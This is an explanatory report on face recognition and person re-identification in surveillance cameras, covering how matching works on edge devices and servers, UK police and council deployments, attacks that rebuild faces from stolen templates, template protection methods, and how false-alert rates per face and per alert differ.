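# Face Recognition and Person Re-identification on Surveillance Cameras: Privacy and Civil-Liberties Risks

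## How cameras recognise and follow people

Face recognition software compares a face in an image with stored faces to find whose it is. Person re-identification, or re-ID, matches images of the same person taken by different cameras or at different times, usually by body, clothing and belongings. It works without the person's name. For most of their history, surveillance cameras did little more than record. With either kind of software, an operator can pick one person out of a crowd or trace that person from one street to the next. The software can run on a chip inside the camera, on a nearby computer or in a distant data centre.

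A woman leaves a railway station, crosses a town centre to a council office, stops at a supermarket and goes home to a block of flats, passing a dozen cameras on the way. An ordinary camera records an unidentified figure in a green coat, and nobody watches the footage unless there is an incident. A camera with live face recognition compares her face with a watchlist of people the operator wants to find, and reports a match if she is on the list or looks enough like someone who is. A re-identification (re-ID) system can link the green coat at the station to the green coat at the supermarket and record the time of each sighting, which reveals her route but not her name. If one camera along the way also recognises her face, her name is linked to the whole route, including the parts where no camera captured her face.

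Face recognition is used to establish who a person is, and person re-identification (re-ID) to find where else the same person appears. In the usual re-ID task, as described in *A Review of Recent Techniques for Person Re-Identification* (Asperti, Fiorilla and colleagues, 2025), an operator has one image of a person (the query) and the software searches a large collection of images (the gallery) for the same person. The images come from cameras whose views do not overlap, so the software cannot just follow a moving shape from one frame to the next. Face recognition can name only people whose faces somebody has already stored, for example after an arrest, but a re-ID gallery includes anyone who walks past one of the cameras.

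### From an image to a match

Face recognition and person re-identification both use a neural network to turn an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Engineers train the network to produce similar lists for pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people. To compare two images, the system calculates how close their lists are and gives closer lists a higher similarity score.

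A template is an embedding that an operator stores to compare with later images. The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), the official glossary for police forces in England and Wales, specifies that live systems search these templates, not the photographs. It adds that templates work only with the algorithm that made them. A force that changes its algorithm must therefore make new templates from the original photographs, which gives it a reason to keep them.

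Face comparison gets harder as the number of stored faces grows. A phone that unlocks for its owner performs one-to-one verification, checking against a single template whether the user is who they claim to be. People passing a surveillance camera don't identify themselves, so the software has to run a one-to-many search, comparing each face with every template on a watchlist. Surrey Police's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)*, a review of privacy risks written jointly with Sussex Police, cites tests with watchlists of 1,000 and 10,000 images, the larger representing deployments by London's Metropolitan Police. With 10,000 images, the software makes 10,000 comparisons for each passing face, any of which could turn up a chance resemblance.

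The threshold is the similarity score above which the system reports a match. Raising it reduces false alerts, where the system matches the person filmed to someone else's watchlist entry, but increases missed matches, where someone on the watchlist passes without an alert. The Surrey and Sussex police forces use a default threshold of 0.64, which is a point on the software's own scale and does not mean a 64 per cent chance that the match is right. Ordinary operators cannot change the setting, but a designated "superuser" can, and the two forces allow a lower threshold when they have specific intelligence.

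Many missed matches have nothing to do with the threshold. The College of Policing explains that rain, glare, a head covering or a glance at the ground can spoil the comparison, and that a camera generally captures faces well enough in only part of the scene it films. The woman in the green coat could cross the whole picture without the camera capturing a usable image of her face.

Police forces use this technology in two main ways. Live face recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist in real time. Retrospective face recognition searches a database for a face taken from recorded footage or a photograph. *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), a UK government factsheet, reports that the pictures for retrospective searches typically come from CCTV, phones, dashcams, video doorbells or social media, and that British forces run more than 25,000 such searches a month on the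 Police National Database. That database holds over 16.5 million facial records, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. Police used retrospective searches to identify 127 suspects after the riots of August 2024. Some forces also have a phone app that lets an officer photograph a person face to face and check the picture immediately.

Devon and Cornwall Police, in their policy on live facial recognition, treat it as fundamentally different from the other two uses because in those someone has decided to submit a particular image. The distinction is a good one. A retrospective search compares one face that already interests an investigator with millions of records, while a live deployment compares everyone who passes the cameras with a comparatively short list. The Metropolitan Police ran 24 live operations in Croydon, south London, between October 2025 and March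 2026. More than 470,000 people walked past the cameras and officers made 173 arrests, or roughly one for every 2,700 people.

A retrospective search of a month's stored footage for one person's face or coat could reveal far more about that person than a single live alert.

### Where the matching runs

Descriptions of "AI cameras" often leave out where the comparison takes place. Security Today's *AI on the Edge* (2023), a trade press article, distinguishes between processing in the camera, on a server on the premises, and in the cloud. Here, edge processing means running the recognition software in the camera or on a computer beside it.

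The usual argument for processing video at the edge, on or near the camera, is cost, because sending it all to a data centre takes a great deal of network capacity. Biometric Update's *Is edge to cloud the future of facial recognition systems* describes an arrangement in which smart cameras or small computers on site process the images and send only a little information to a central server. Some cameras can work without the server. Jadhav's *Smart cameras built in capacity makes for facial recognition fit* gives the example of a network camera that holds the face database in its own memory, which best suits small installations such as a home.

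The trade article *What is the continuing role for server-based video analytics?* points out that face recognition by definition requires a comparison with stored records, and that these are generally kept on a server, which handles large databases and repeated queries better than a camera does. Following one person across several cameras also requires combining the cameras' data. Many systems will therefore do the first analysis in the camera and the final comparison elsewhere.

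In the Surrey and Sussex design for police vans, the cameras feed a standalone laptop or server inside the van. This computer has no connection to the police network, and the supplier, the Japanese company NEC, has no remote access to it. An operator carries the watchlist to the van on an encrypted USB stick. The software makes a template of every face it extracts from the video, compares it with the watchlist and deletes the template immediately if nothing matches. If it finds a possible match, it saves the face and the wider frame around it, and a person reviews the alert before officers approach anyone.

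An isolated machine like this gives the force control over its data. The supplier cannot see the data, and an intruder on the police network could not reach the templates in the van. The isolation does not cover the original watchlist, which staff first save in a secure folder on the force's own computer system. Households can also choose between storing and processing camera footage locally or in the cloud. Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, notes that Eufy's and Google Nest's policies allow them to give police footage from the cloud without the camera owner's consent in a life-threatening emergency. An owner whose camera stores and processes everything locally has more say over what the police receive.

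Local processing gives the owner control but does little to protect the privacy of passers-by. The van makes a template of each face it extracts whether or not it is connected to anything, and a neighbour walking past a doorbell camera gains little from having the recognition happen inside the doorbell. Local processing may also make oversight harder. A central server can keep a single log of every search for an inspector to read. If a few hundred cameras each hold their own settings and watchlist, the inspector has to check each one, unless the operator collects the records centrally.

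For several of the most important deployments, it is not known where the matching takes place. The Metropolitan Police's June 2026 press release on live facial recognition (LFR), *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*, describes vans that house both the cameras and the computers. In Croydon, the force instead fixed cameras to lampposts and monitored the feeds remotely. It describes the system as otherwise working like the vans, but that leaves unclear whether the comparison ran on the lamppost, in a police building or somewhere else.

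### Who operates the cameras, and what worries critics

Police forces are the most visible users. Thirteen of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using live face recognition in March 2026, according to POST, and more have started since. Avon and Somerset Police (2026) planned a first deployment in Bath for 25 November, using equipment and expertise borrowed from South Wales Police.

Councils' use of face recognition has attracted less attention. Liberty Investigates, in *Councils are using facial recognition technology in CCTV cameras* (2026), obtained figures under freedom of information law showing face recognition enabled on 130 cameras in Preston and 193 in North Tyneside. It describes the technology as embedded in the cameras, but it is unclear whether faces are also compared with a watchlist inside the camera or elsewhere. North Tyneside uses watchlists on all 193 cameras. Preston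 said it used a watchlist on only one, an indoor camera for spotting people banned from the town hall, in a contact centre where residents go for help with welfare and benefits. It is unclear what face recognition does on Preston's other cameras.

Shops use the technology against theft. One Sainsbury's supermarket in London paused it in August 2026 after a man was wrongly accused of shoplifting there. Landlords and households can install it too. These uses are the hardest to avoid because people pass the same cameras every time they go home. Many of North Tyneside's cameras are in housing blocks.

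Critics raise four concerns about all these operators, the oldest of which is continuous monitoring. In 2016 The Perpetual Line-Up's *A Risk Framework for Law Enforcement Face Recognition* sorted American police uses by risk, based partly on whether a search targeted a suspect or included everyone, and whether the people searched could know about it. It rated searching for a suspect's face among arrest photographs as moderate risk, and continuous searches of live video as very high risk because they would identify people secretly, at a distance and without suspicion. According to the report, the technology of the time probably limited live watchlists to a small number of people, but that limit was expected to disappear. Watchlists of 10,000 images suggest that it has at least loosened considerably.

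In *The Dawn of Robot Surveillance*, a report for the American Civil Liberties Union, Stanley (2019) argued that video had become cheap to collect but remained expensive to watch, so most footage went unseen and people's movements stayed "practically obscure" even when cameras recorded them. Software that analyses the footage removes that protection without any new cameras. Stanley listed person re-identification among the tasks that were still hard for computers. By 2025, Asperti and colleagues reported that the best methods had come close to the maximum scores on the standard tests, although models trained on one set of footage tend to perform poorly in new surroundings.

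British police use of face recognition is still narrower than the uses either report warned about. The Metropolitan Police switched on the Croydon cameras only while officers were present and deleted each watchlist afterwards. A council network with watchlists on nearly 200 fixed cameras is closer to those uses.

The second concern is function creep, in which a system is extended to purposes, people or users beyond those it was introduced for. Modern cameras make this easy. Liberty Investigates found that manufacturers market them with a range of functions, from weapon detection to spotting "aggressive behaviour", and that the buyer chooses which to switch on. Some councils own cameras capable of face recognition but have not yet used it. They could start by changing the settings, without installing new poles or cables that would alert residents. Other organisations can also begin to use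 a system. In North Tyneside, the council runs the watchlists, and Northumbria Police ask it to add people.

The third risk is unequal errors. If software confuses some groups of people more often than others, those groups bear more of the wrongful stops and accusations. The evidence differs by system. In tests summarised in the government's factsheet, the National Physical Laboratory found no statistically significant differences by age, gender or ethnicity in the live system used by the Metropolitan and South Wales forces, at the settings they use. The same laboratory found that the algorithm used to search the Police National Database was, in limited circumstances, more likely to return wrong people from some demographic groups. A good result for the live system is therefore not evidence that a database search treats groups equally, let alone a supermarket's system.

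The last concern is weak rules, and the British government largely agrees with its critics about them. *Police use of facial recognition* describes the legal framework for the police as "complicated, inflexible and difficult to understand" and its oversight as "fragmented", and ministers have consulted on a new framework. Existing law applies in the meantime. In April 2026 the Metropolitan Police defeated a court challenge to their policy on live facial recognition, which the judges held to be compatible with human rights law. However, the national guidance on who may go on a watchlist is written for police forces, not councils. Preston and North Tyneside councils introduced their cameras without consulting the public.

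## What the camera computes, keeps and sends

Someone walking past one of North Tyneside's cameras cannot tell what it does with her face or how long it keeps the result. But engineers have published the general method in detail, and face recognition systems follow much the same sequence whether they run in a camera, a van or a data centre.

### One frame through the system

Video is a series of still frames, commonly 25 or 30 a second. A first neural network, the detector, searches each frame for faces and draws a box around every one it finds. The software then locates a few landmarks, such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth, and rotates, shifts and scales the face until they sit in standard positions. *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (2026), a design for monitoring crowds at mass gatherings, crops every face to 112 by 112 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, each crop contains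 37,632 numbers. The recognition network reduces these to 512 numbers, called the embedding.

To compare two embeddings, many systems treat them as arrows and measure the angle between them. *City Sentinel* (2026), a design for a city-wide surveillance system, uses the standard formula:

S = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Here x is the embedding of the passing face and y is a stored template. The software multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products (x · y) and divides the sum by the product of the two arrows' lengths. The score S is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. *City Sentinel* reports a match above 0.35 and *Drishti* above 0.72, although both use the same type of recognition network, so a score means little unless you know which system produced it.

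The operator and the supplier decide what happens next. After a match, the software usually sends an alert with the place and time. If there is no match, it can delete the embedding at once, as the Surrey and Sussex police vans do, or store it as a template for later searches. Whether the software deletes or stores the embedding, it processes the person filmed in the same way up to that point.

The software doesn't have to repeat every step for every frame. Baobaid and Meribout (2025), in *Edge-GPU Based Face Tracking for Face Detection and Recognition Acceleration*, ran the whole sequence on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small Nvidia computer that can sit beside the cameras. They put a tracker between detection and recognition. It gives each new face an ID number and follows it from frame to frame, so the recognition network needs to process that face only once. The system handled 290 high-definition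 frames a second, with an average of six faces in each, which is about what ten ordinary cameras produce. But the software keeps the first identity it assigns, so an early mistake can stay with a person for as long as the tracker follows her.

### Fitting the networks onto a small chip

Some of the most accurate face recognition networks have more than 100 million parameters, the numbers that a network learns in training. That is too many for most cameras, so engineers design smaller networks and store the parameters less precisely.

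Small networks now score almost as well as large ones on standard tests. *FaceLiVTv2* (Setyawan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents four versions of a small network, with 2.9 to 8.5 million parameters. The largest scored an average of 0.69 percentage points lower on three common tests than a network with 14 times as many parameters. Each version took about five milliseconds to produce an embedding on the Jetson AGX Orin and less than one millisecond on an iPhone 15 Pro.

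Those tests mostly use fairly clear photographs. On TinyFace, a collection of naturally low-resolution faces that better resembles surveillance footage, the four versions ranked the right person first in only 46 to 50 per cent of searches. A much larger network designed for low-resolution images did so in 70 per cent. Shrinking the network therefore reduces accuracy only slightly on clear pictures but possibly a lot on poor ones, which are common from a camera on a tall pole.

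The second method, quantisation, stores each parameter in one byte (8 bits) instead of the usual four. *Real-time Mask Detection on Google Edge TPU* (2020) used it to shrink a network of 5.5 million parameters from 22.9 to 5.4 megabytes, to fit a Google chip for small devices. The loss of accuracy can be modest. *Ef-QuantFace* (2024) reports about 95.6 to 95.8 per cent for a low-precision face recognition network on IJB-C, a demanding test. Setyawan and colleagues list 96.8 per cent for a conventional network of 44 million parameters, although the two figures come from different set-ups. The loss can also be larger for some groups of people than it is on average.

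These results don't show that every camera can do the job alone, because the Jetson AGX Orin is considerably more powerful than the processor in a typical camera. Baobaid and Meribout cite earlier tests in which the much cheaper Jetson Nano managed about four frames a second with up to three faces in view, and a Raspberry Pi hobby computer managed only one frame a second. Both tests used older software that needed more computation. But recognition doesn't need smooth video. At four frames a second, the software has a dozen chances to recognize a person who takes three seconds to cross the scene.

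Comparing faces is a small part of the computation. Checking one face against a watchlist of 10,000 people takes about five million multiplications, while the *FaceLiVTv2* networks need between 90 and 309 million operations to produce the face's embedding. *Drishti* reports searching up to 50,000 templates in under two milliseconds. Large databases and repeated searches are still better handled by a server, but a watchlist the size of those the police now use could fit in the camera.

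### How little space a face needs

*FaceNet* (2015), an influential early system from Google, used embeddings of 128 numbers and could store each in one byte without losing accuracy. If the same holds for today's 512-number embeddings, a template takes up 512 bytes, about as much as a few sentences of plain text. *City Sentinel* uses the more common four bytes per number, or about two kilobytes per template.

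The table compares the storage needed for 100,000 faces a day, at one template per face, with that for continuous video at 4 megabits a second, a plausible rate for a high-definition camera. Only a very busy place would produce so many faces. For comparison, the Metropolitan Police's cameras in Croydon averaged about 20,000 passers-by per operation.

| What the operator keeps | Size per face | One day | One year |
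|---|---|---|---|
| Template, one byte per number | 512 bytes | 51 MB | 19 GB |
| Template, four bytes per number | 2 KB | 205 MB | 75 GB |
| Uncompressed face crop, 112 × 112 pixels | 38 KB | 3.8 GB | 1.4 TB |
| Continuous video at 4 Mbit/s | not applicable | 43 GB | 16 TB |

A year of templates fits on an ordinary memory card. A camera that sends only templates sends roughly 800 times less data than one that sends all its video. The Police National Database's 16.5 million facial records would take up about 8.4 gigabytes as templates that use one byte per value.

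Other ways of saving bandwidth achieve much less. *Reconfigurable Cyber-Physical System for Critical Infrastructure Protection in Smart Cities* (Isern, Deniz and colleagues, 2020) describes a system in which small computers beside the cameras detected people and a cloud server recognised their faces from the video. The system lowered the picture quality whenever nothing relevant was happening, which cut traffic by about 75 per cent in a real-world example. Even at the lowest quality, one camera would send about 35 gigabytes a day.

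Moving recognition into the camera keeps footage out of central archives and off the network, where someone might intercept it. It also removes one of the main costs of a very large camera network. Stanley argued that the expense of watching video once kept most people's movements obscure. With edge processing, an operator saves on transmission as well as staff.

### The privacy case for edge processing

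In the best version of edge processing, footage stays on the camera, which checks each face in a fraction of a second, deletes it and sends nothing unless there is a match. There is no central archive for hackers to steal, other agencies to request or employees to browse. This is better for nearly everyone who walks past than a system that uploads every frame and keeps it for a month.

Companies that sell the technology emphasise this. *Balancing Personal Privacy and Public Safety with Edge AI*, an article by the AI chip maker Hailo, claims that local processing reduces the risk of interception and confines a breach to one device. It adds that cameras can record only relevant events and anonymise what they store. Hailo offers no measurements, but the first two claims are reasonable. The Surrey and Sussex vans also show that a police force can run a system that deletes non-matches immediately.

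Immediate deletion doesn't undo the scan, and courts have held that even a momentary scan engages the right to privacy. Nearly all of these benefits also depend on how someone has configured the device.

The supplier or the operator can change that configuration, often remotely. In the system that Isern and colleagues built, the cloud server sends commands that change the resolution and frame rate of the video each camera transmits. These commands are meant to save bandwidth, but a similar command could make a camera keep non-matching templates for a month instead of deleting them. The templates would take up only 51 megabytes a day, so the camera would not need a bigger memory card, and people walking past would not notice the change. Operators used to have a practical reason to delete footage because storing it was expensive, but templates are so small that this reason no longer applies.

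Some information also has to leave the camera, or the system would be useless. An alert reveals where a particular person was and when, which may be more sensitive than hours of unwatched video. *Drishti* uses face recognition to find missing people at large events, and a confirmed match sends the person's photograph, with the zone and time of the sighting, to every user of its app within the event area. This may help to find a lost child quickly, but it would also help anyone in the crowd whom a missing adult was trying to avoid, whether or not the recognition ran on the camera.

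If the cameras do the matching, the operator must send each one a copy of the watchlist, and each additional copy increases the risk of theft. When the operator removes someone from the list, every camera must delete that person from its copy, including any cameras that are offline at the time. *City Sentinel* avoids many copies by holding templates in the memory of a shared system that receives the camera streams, and refreshes them every five seconds. If North Tyneside's cameras compare faces on board, which is unclear, the council could have up to 193 copies to keep secure and up to date.

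Nobody outside the organisation can easily confirm that deletion happens. An inspector who finds old templates on a camera has proved a breach of the rules, but finding none shows only what was on that device that day, and a later software update could change its behaviour. Inspectors would need to know which software version each camera runs, what that version does with non-matches, and whether anyone has altered it. Hailo says an advantage of a distributed network is that each system can adopt its own algorithms, but that would make inspection even harder.

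### What a stolen camera holds

Surveillance cameras in public places are often unattended, so thieves can steal them. In September 2026 a group calling itself stegan0gram said it had stolen a camera made by Flock, an American company best known for number-plate readers. According to TechSpot's *Hackers stole a Flock camera and found 27,321 video clips* (2026), the group found the clips along with 1.6 million images and an encryption key.

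The case supports part of the argument for edge processing. In *Hackers took home a stolen Flock camera. What they found was massive*, Sinkewicz (2026) reports that, according to a former Secret Service cybercrime expert, the theft did not appear to have compromised the company's wider cloud network. The damage seems to have been limited to one device, which is consistent with Hailo's article. But that device held 1.6 million images, so local storage can still be large. If the images had been one-byte face templates, they would have taken up less than one gigabyte.

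### Rebuilding a face from its template

Recent research has shown that a stolen template can do harm outside the system it came from, even though nobody can read its 512 numbers as a face and it works only with the algorithm that made it.

Han, Li and Denzler (2026), in *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models*, trained a small network to translate the templates of one recognition system into a form that an existing image generator accepts. The generator then produced a realistic portrait in under three seconds. An attacker using this method needs a leaked template and the ability to run other photographs through the same recognition software, but doesn't need to know how the software works. If the software runs in a camera on general sale, an attacker might gain that ability by buying the same model of camera.

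The researchers then tested the portraits on four other recognition systems. For portraits made from the templates of two ordinary systems, the average acceptance rates were 77 and 84 per cent. The researchers also attacked four "privacy-preserving" systems, which disguise the image before producing the embedding. The average rates were still between 68 and 84 per cent, so the disguise evidently gave little protection. When the researchers used less than 30 per cent of the numbers in a template, one of the systems still accepted about a third of the portraits.

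Until recently, an attacker also needed to know which software had produced the template. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) partly removed this requirement in *GMoE-FTI*. They sorted the main recognition networks published since 2015 into five families, according to how their templates are distributed in space, and trained a translator for one network in each. Another network estimates which family an unknown template most resembles and mixes the five translators accordingly. Between 92 and 99.8 per cent of the rebuilt faces matched the original photograph for the five networks used in training, and 35 to 47 per cent matched for networks not used in training. Earlier methods had a match rate of about 1 per cent on the latter, no better than chance.

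Both studies make the attack look somewhat easier than it would be in practice. They count a match at a setting that also accepts one in every hundred comparisons between different people. With a watchlist of 10,000, that setting would produce about 100 false matches for every passer-by, so a live system has to be much stricter. When Shen and colleagues allowed only one false match in a thousand comparisons, success on unfamiliar networks fell to between 25 and 37 per cent. Success was also lower, at around 20 per cent with the looser setting, when they compared the rebuilt face with a different photograph of the same person. Han and colleagues' average success rate for one system fell from 84 to 63 per cent when the templates came from small, low-resolution pictures.

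Even so, someone who steals 100,000 templates doesn't need to reconstruct a face from every one. *LBFTI* (2026), another study of face reconstruction, lists leaked databases, internal breaches and interception in transit as ways to obtain templates. An attacker can also learn about a person from a template without reconstructing the face. *A Deeper Dive into the Irreversibility of PolyProtect* (Krivokuća Hahn, Maceiras and Marcel, 2026) cites earlier work that extracted sex, race, age and hair colour directly from embeddings. Operators should therefore guard stored templates as carefully as photographs.

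### Protecting templates, and the cost

People cannot change their faces as they would a stolen password, so an international standard sets three requirements for protected templates, which *IDFace* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2025) summarises. A protected template should be irreversible, so that nobody can feasibly recover the face from it. It should be revocable, so that the operator can replace it with a new one made from the same face. It should also be unlinkable, so that two protected templates do not reveal that they come from the same person.

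*Deep CNN Face Matchers Inherently Support Revocable Biometric Templates* (2025) proposes a simple way to revoke stolen templates. The operator keeps several equally accurate recognition networks and, after a theft, switches to another one to make new templates. The stolen templates no longer work in the system. To make the new templates, the operator would normally need the original photographs or have to enrol everyone again, and re-enrolment is hardly practical for a police watchlist. The stolen templates also remain a risk after the switch, because a portrait rebuilt from one of them may well match in the new system.

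PolyProtect, the method that Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues studied, scrambles the template itself. It takes five numbers of the embedding at a time (v₁ to v₅) and combines them into one:

p₁ = c₁v₁^e₁ + c₂v₂^e₂ + c₃v₃^e₃ + c₄v₄^e₄ + c₅v₅^e₅

The multipliers c and the powers e form a secret key, normally a different one for each person. The 512 numbers are reduced to between 103 and 508, depending on how much the groups of five overlap. Many different embeddings could have produced the same result, so in theory nobody can work backwards to the right one. But an attacker only needs to find an embedding close enough to the original to pass as the same person.

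The researchers tested PolyProtect against an attacker who knew the method and the key. With random keys, the attack succeeded on 68 to 100 per cent of templates. When they tested each key against their own attack before using it, and discarded keys that did not resist it, the success rate fell to between 0 and 4.4 per cent.

The safer keys made recognition worse. At the overlap the researchers recommend, the share of same-person pairs that the system failed to match rose from 0.1 to about 1.5 per cent on well-lit studio photographs. On infrared pictures of drivers in their cars, it rose from 1.1 per cent to between 5.8 and 8.5 per cent, depending on the recognition network. Finding a safe key took an average of about 25 to 30 minutes per person, so one computer would need roughly six or seven months for a watchlist of 10,000 people.

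With a shared key, the software would have to scramble each passing face only once, not once for every person on the watchlist. Krivokuća Hahn, Maceiras and Marcel (2026), in *Is it Possible to Generate Irreversible PolyProtected Templates from Face Embeddings*, found that a carefully chosen key can protect everyone in a system. But templates made with the same key can be linked. The researchers want this so that aid agencies can detect people who have registered twice, and two camera operators with the same key could compare their lists in the same way.

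Encrypted matching provides stronger protection. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, but it is usually very slow. Kim and colleagues speed it up by simplifying the templates. Of the 512 numbers in each template, they change the 341 largest in absolute value to +1 or −1 and set the rest to zero, so that a comparison needs only additions. Their system searched a million encrypted templates in 0.13 to 0.75 seconds on a desktop processor, compared with 0.06 seconds without encryption. It needed 4.1 to 6.6 gigabytes of storage instead of 2. In one identification test, it correctly found 95.2 to 96 per cent of people, down from 96.4 per cent.

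Even the slowest version could, on average, keep up with 100,000 faces a day, though perhaps not at rush hour. The harder problem for a camera is where to put the key. Kim and colleagues keep the decryption key on a separate server, so a thief who takes the encrypted database cannot read it. A camera using this design would have to contact that server for every search. If the key were in the camera instead, a thief might get both the key and the database. PolyProtect has the same problem, since a camera needs the key to scramble passing faces. It is therefore realistic to assume that an attacker with a stolen camera knows the key.

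Han and colleagues also attacked protected templates by training their network on the scrambled versions. PolyProtect worked fairly well for three of the four recognition systems, which accepted 6 to 15 per cent of the rebuilt faces. The fourth, MobileFace, accepted 50 per cent. A second method, MLP-Hash, did much worse, with 55 to 82 per cent accepted, although the researchers used a single fixed key for everyone, which probably weakened it. MobileFace accepted rebuilt faces most often in nearly every test, and it is a small network meant for devices with limited computing power, the kind of network most likely to fit in a camera.

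All these methods mainly protect people whose templates the operator stores. To search a watchlist, the software must first make an unprotected embedding of each passing face, and in Kim and colleagues' system the matching computer receives it unencrypted. Passers-by who are not on the list still depend mainly on the camera actually deleting their embeddings.

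## How a watchlist match is made, and how often it is wrong

Before a passer-by's embedding is deleted, the software decides whether it matches anyone on the watchlist. A false match may lead police to stop someone who has done nothing. Police forces describe false matches as extremely rare, at around one for every 300,000 faces scanned, while critics point to deployments where most or all of the alerts were false. Both can be accurate, because police usually divide the number of false matches by the number of faces scanned, and critics divide it by the number of alerts.

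### The threshold rule

The software calculates the similarity score S, often a cosine, between the passing face x and each of the N templates on the watchlist, y₁ to y_N. It keeps only the highest score and compares it with the threshold T:

alert if max S(x, yᵢ) ≥ T

Typical thresholds are about 0.6 for NEC's software and 55, on a different scale, for that of Corsight, another supplier to British police.

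No threshold could have accepted every correct match and rejected every wrong one when Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, tested NEC's software at the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. In about 4,000 searches with good still photographs, the highest score between two different people was 0.653, excluding a pair of identical twins. The right person scored lower than that in 13 searches, typically because of reflections in glasses or shadows over the eyes.

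Matching faces in video of a busy street is harder. In the summer of 2022, 401 people from acting agencies and the police cadets walked past police cameras at five live deployments in London and Cardiff, most of them about ten times. The laboratory later replayed the footage with the volunteers' photographs on the watchlist to count how often the software missed them. It also replayed the footage with a watchlist containing only other people's custody photographs, about 180,000 of them, so any match with a volunteer had to be false.

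The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested Corsight's software on the same footage. The table shows how its errors change with the threshold.

| Threshold | Listed people recognised | Listed people missed | False alerts, watchlist of 18,000 | False alerts, watchlist of 1,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 6.2% | 1 in 830 | 1 in 8,300 |
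| 50 | 91.7% | 8.3% | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 19,000 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 10.7% | 1 in 5,700 | 1 in 57,000 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 13.3% | 1 in 20,000 | below 1 in 100,000 |
| 63 | 83.1% | 16.9% | below 1 in 20,000 | below 1 in 100,000 |

Raising the threshold from 45 to 60 roughly doubles the share of listed people the software misses, but cuts false alerts by a factor of about 24. NEC's software showed a similar pattern. At a threshold of 0.56, it recognised 94 per cent of listed volunteers and gave a false alert on 1.15 per cent of passes, against the full list of 178,000 pictures. At 0.64, it gave no false alerts but recognised only 79 per cent. Surrey and Sussex police use 0.64 by default, so if their version performs like the one in the test, it would miss about one listed person in five.

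Operators can also change the minimum image quality the software accepts for a face. When Mansfield lowered this minimum for the London footage and left the threshold at 0.60, overall recognition rose from 85 to 89 per cent, and false alerts rose from 0.25 to 0.30 per cent of passes. The laboratory could lower it only so far because the servers had to keep up with live video. A small chip inside a camera would probably reach that limit sooner and have to ignore more blurred or half-turned faces.

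### Why longer watchlists produce more false alerts

Let q be the chance that a passing face falsely matches any one template. If the comparisons are independent, the chance F that the face falsely matches at least one of N templates is:

F = 1 − (1 − q)^N

When F is small, it is very close to N × q, so doubling the watchlist doubles the false alerts. In the Corsight test at threshold 55, F was about 0.17 per cent with 180,000 pictures, which makes q roughly one in 100 million. But with a watchlist of 18,000 pictures, the system compares each passer-by with every picture, so it produces a false alert for about every 5,700 people. The laboratory used this proportional rule to estimate the figures for the two shorter lists in the table. The estimates also assume that a short list contains much the same mix of people as the long one.

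At the same threshold, a live search of the 16.5 million records in the Police National Database would falsely match about one passer-by in seven. Live face recognition of this quality therefore needs a fairly short list. A force that lengthens its list has to accept more false alerts or raise the threshold and miss more of the people on it. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) records a list of 2,734 at a shopping precinct on 13 December 2025 and one of 9,290 in the city centre six days later. If the threshold was unchanged, each person passing the second deployment was more than three times as likely to set off a false alert as someone passing the first.

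### Errors per face and errors per alert

In the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police counted 3,147,436 faces, 2,077 alerts and 10 false alerts. The matching normally ran on computers in the force's vans. These counts give two error rates:

- 10 ÷ 3,147,436 = 0.0003 per cent of faces, or about one in 315,000
- 10 ÷ 2,077 = 0.48 per cent of alerts, or about one in 208

The false-alert rate per face is the chance that the system will flag a passer-by by mistake. An officer who has just received an alert needs the rate per alert, which is the chance that the system has flagged the wrong person. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) quotes only the rate per face, although the force also did well on the rate per alert.

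The two rates can be much further apart. *London's Metropolitan Police scanned 8,600 people's faces without their consent last week* (The Verge Today) describes a deployment at Oxford Circus in early 2020 that produced eight alerts, only one of them correct. The seven false alerts were 0.08 per cent of faces scanned but 88 per cent of alerts. Using the first rate, the force could truthfully have said its software was right about more than 99.9 per cent of the people it scanned. Mansfield gives a similar false-alert rate per face for earlier versions of NEC's software, about one per 1,000 with a watchlist of 2,000 to 4,000. The technology has clearly improved since then.

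Police in Western Australia and their critics had a related dispute over error rates in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026), citing a Guardian report, says the force scanned 1,380,882 faces in five months, with nine false alerts, and announced an error rate of 0.00065 per cent. The cameras were on or near police vehicles, but it is unclear where the matching ran. Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia objected that the true rate will depend on how many of the 122 people arrested are convicted.

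Rowlings's measure is closer to a test of whether the right people are on the watchlist than a test of the software, because a court may acquit someone whom the camera recognised correctly. The number of alerts would be more useful, but the coverage gives it only for three operations at an agricultural show. A rough estimate of the false share is still possible. The alerts led to 122 arrests, conversations with 146 registered sex offenders and 10 people found for welfare checks. If these groups do not overlap and there were no other correct alerts, about 3 per cent of all alerts were false, several times the Metropolitan Police's share.

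The number of arrests is also a poor measure of accuracy in London. The Metropolitan Police made 962 arrests from the 2,077 alerts, but most of the other alerts were not mistakes. The watchlist includes people under court orders, such as some sex offenders, and officers may just check that they are complying.

### Where wanted people are rare

British Transport Police ran a live facial recognition trial at London railway stations from February to July 2026. They use NEC's software, according to Public Sector Executive's *British Transport Police launch six month live facial recognition trial*, but it is unclear where the matching runs. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reports that by June the system had scanned over 330,000 faces and produced one alert, which was false. Carter (2026), in *Fraser Sampson questions British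 Transport Police Facial Recognition In London trial*, reports that the total passed half a million faces over 18 deployments without another alert.

The railway police had one false alert in 500,000 faces and no correct alerts. Their error rate was slightly lower than the Metropolitan Police's when measured per face, but 100 per cent when measured per alert.

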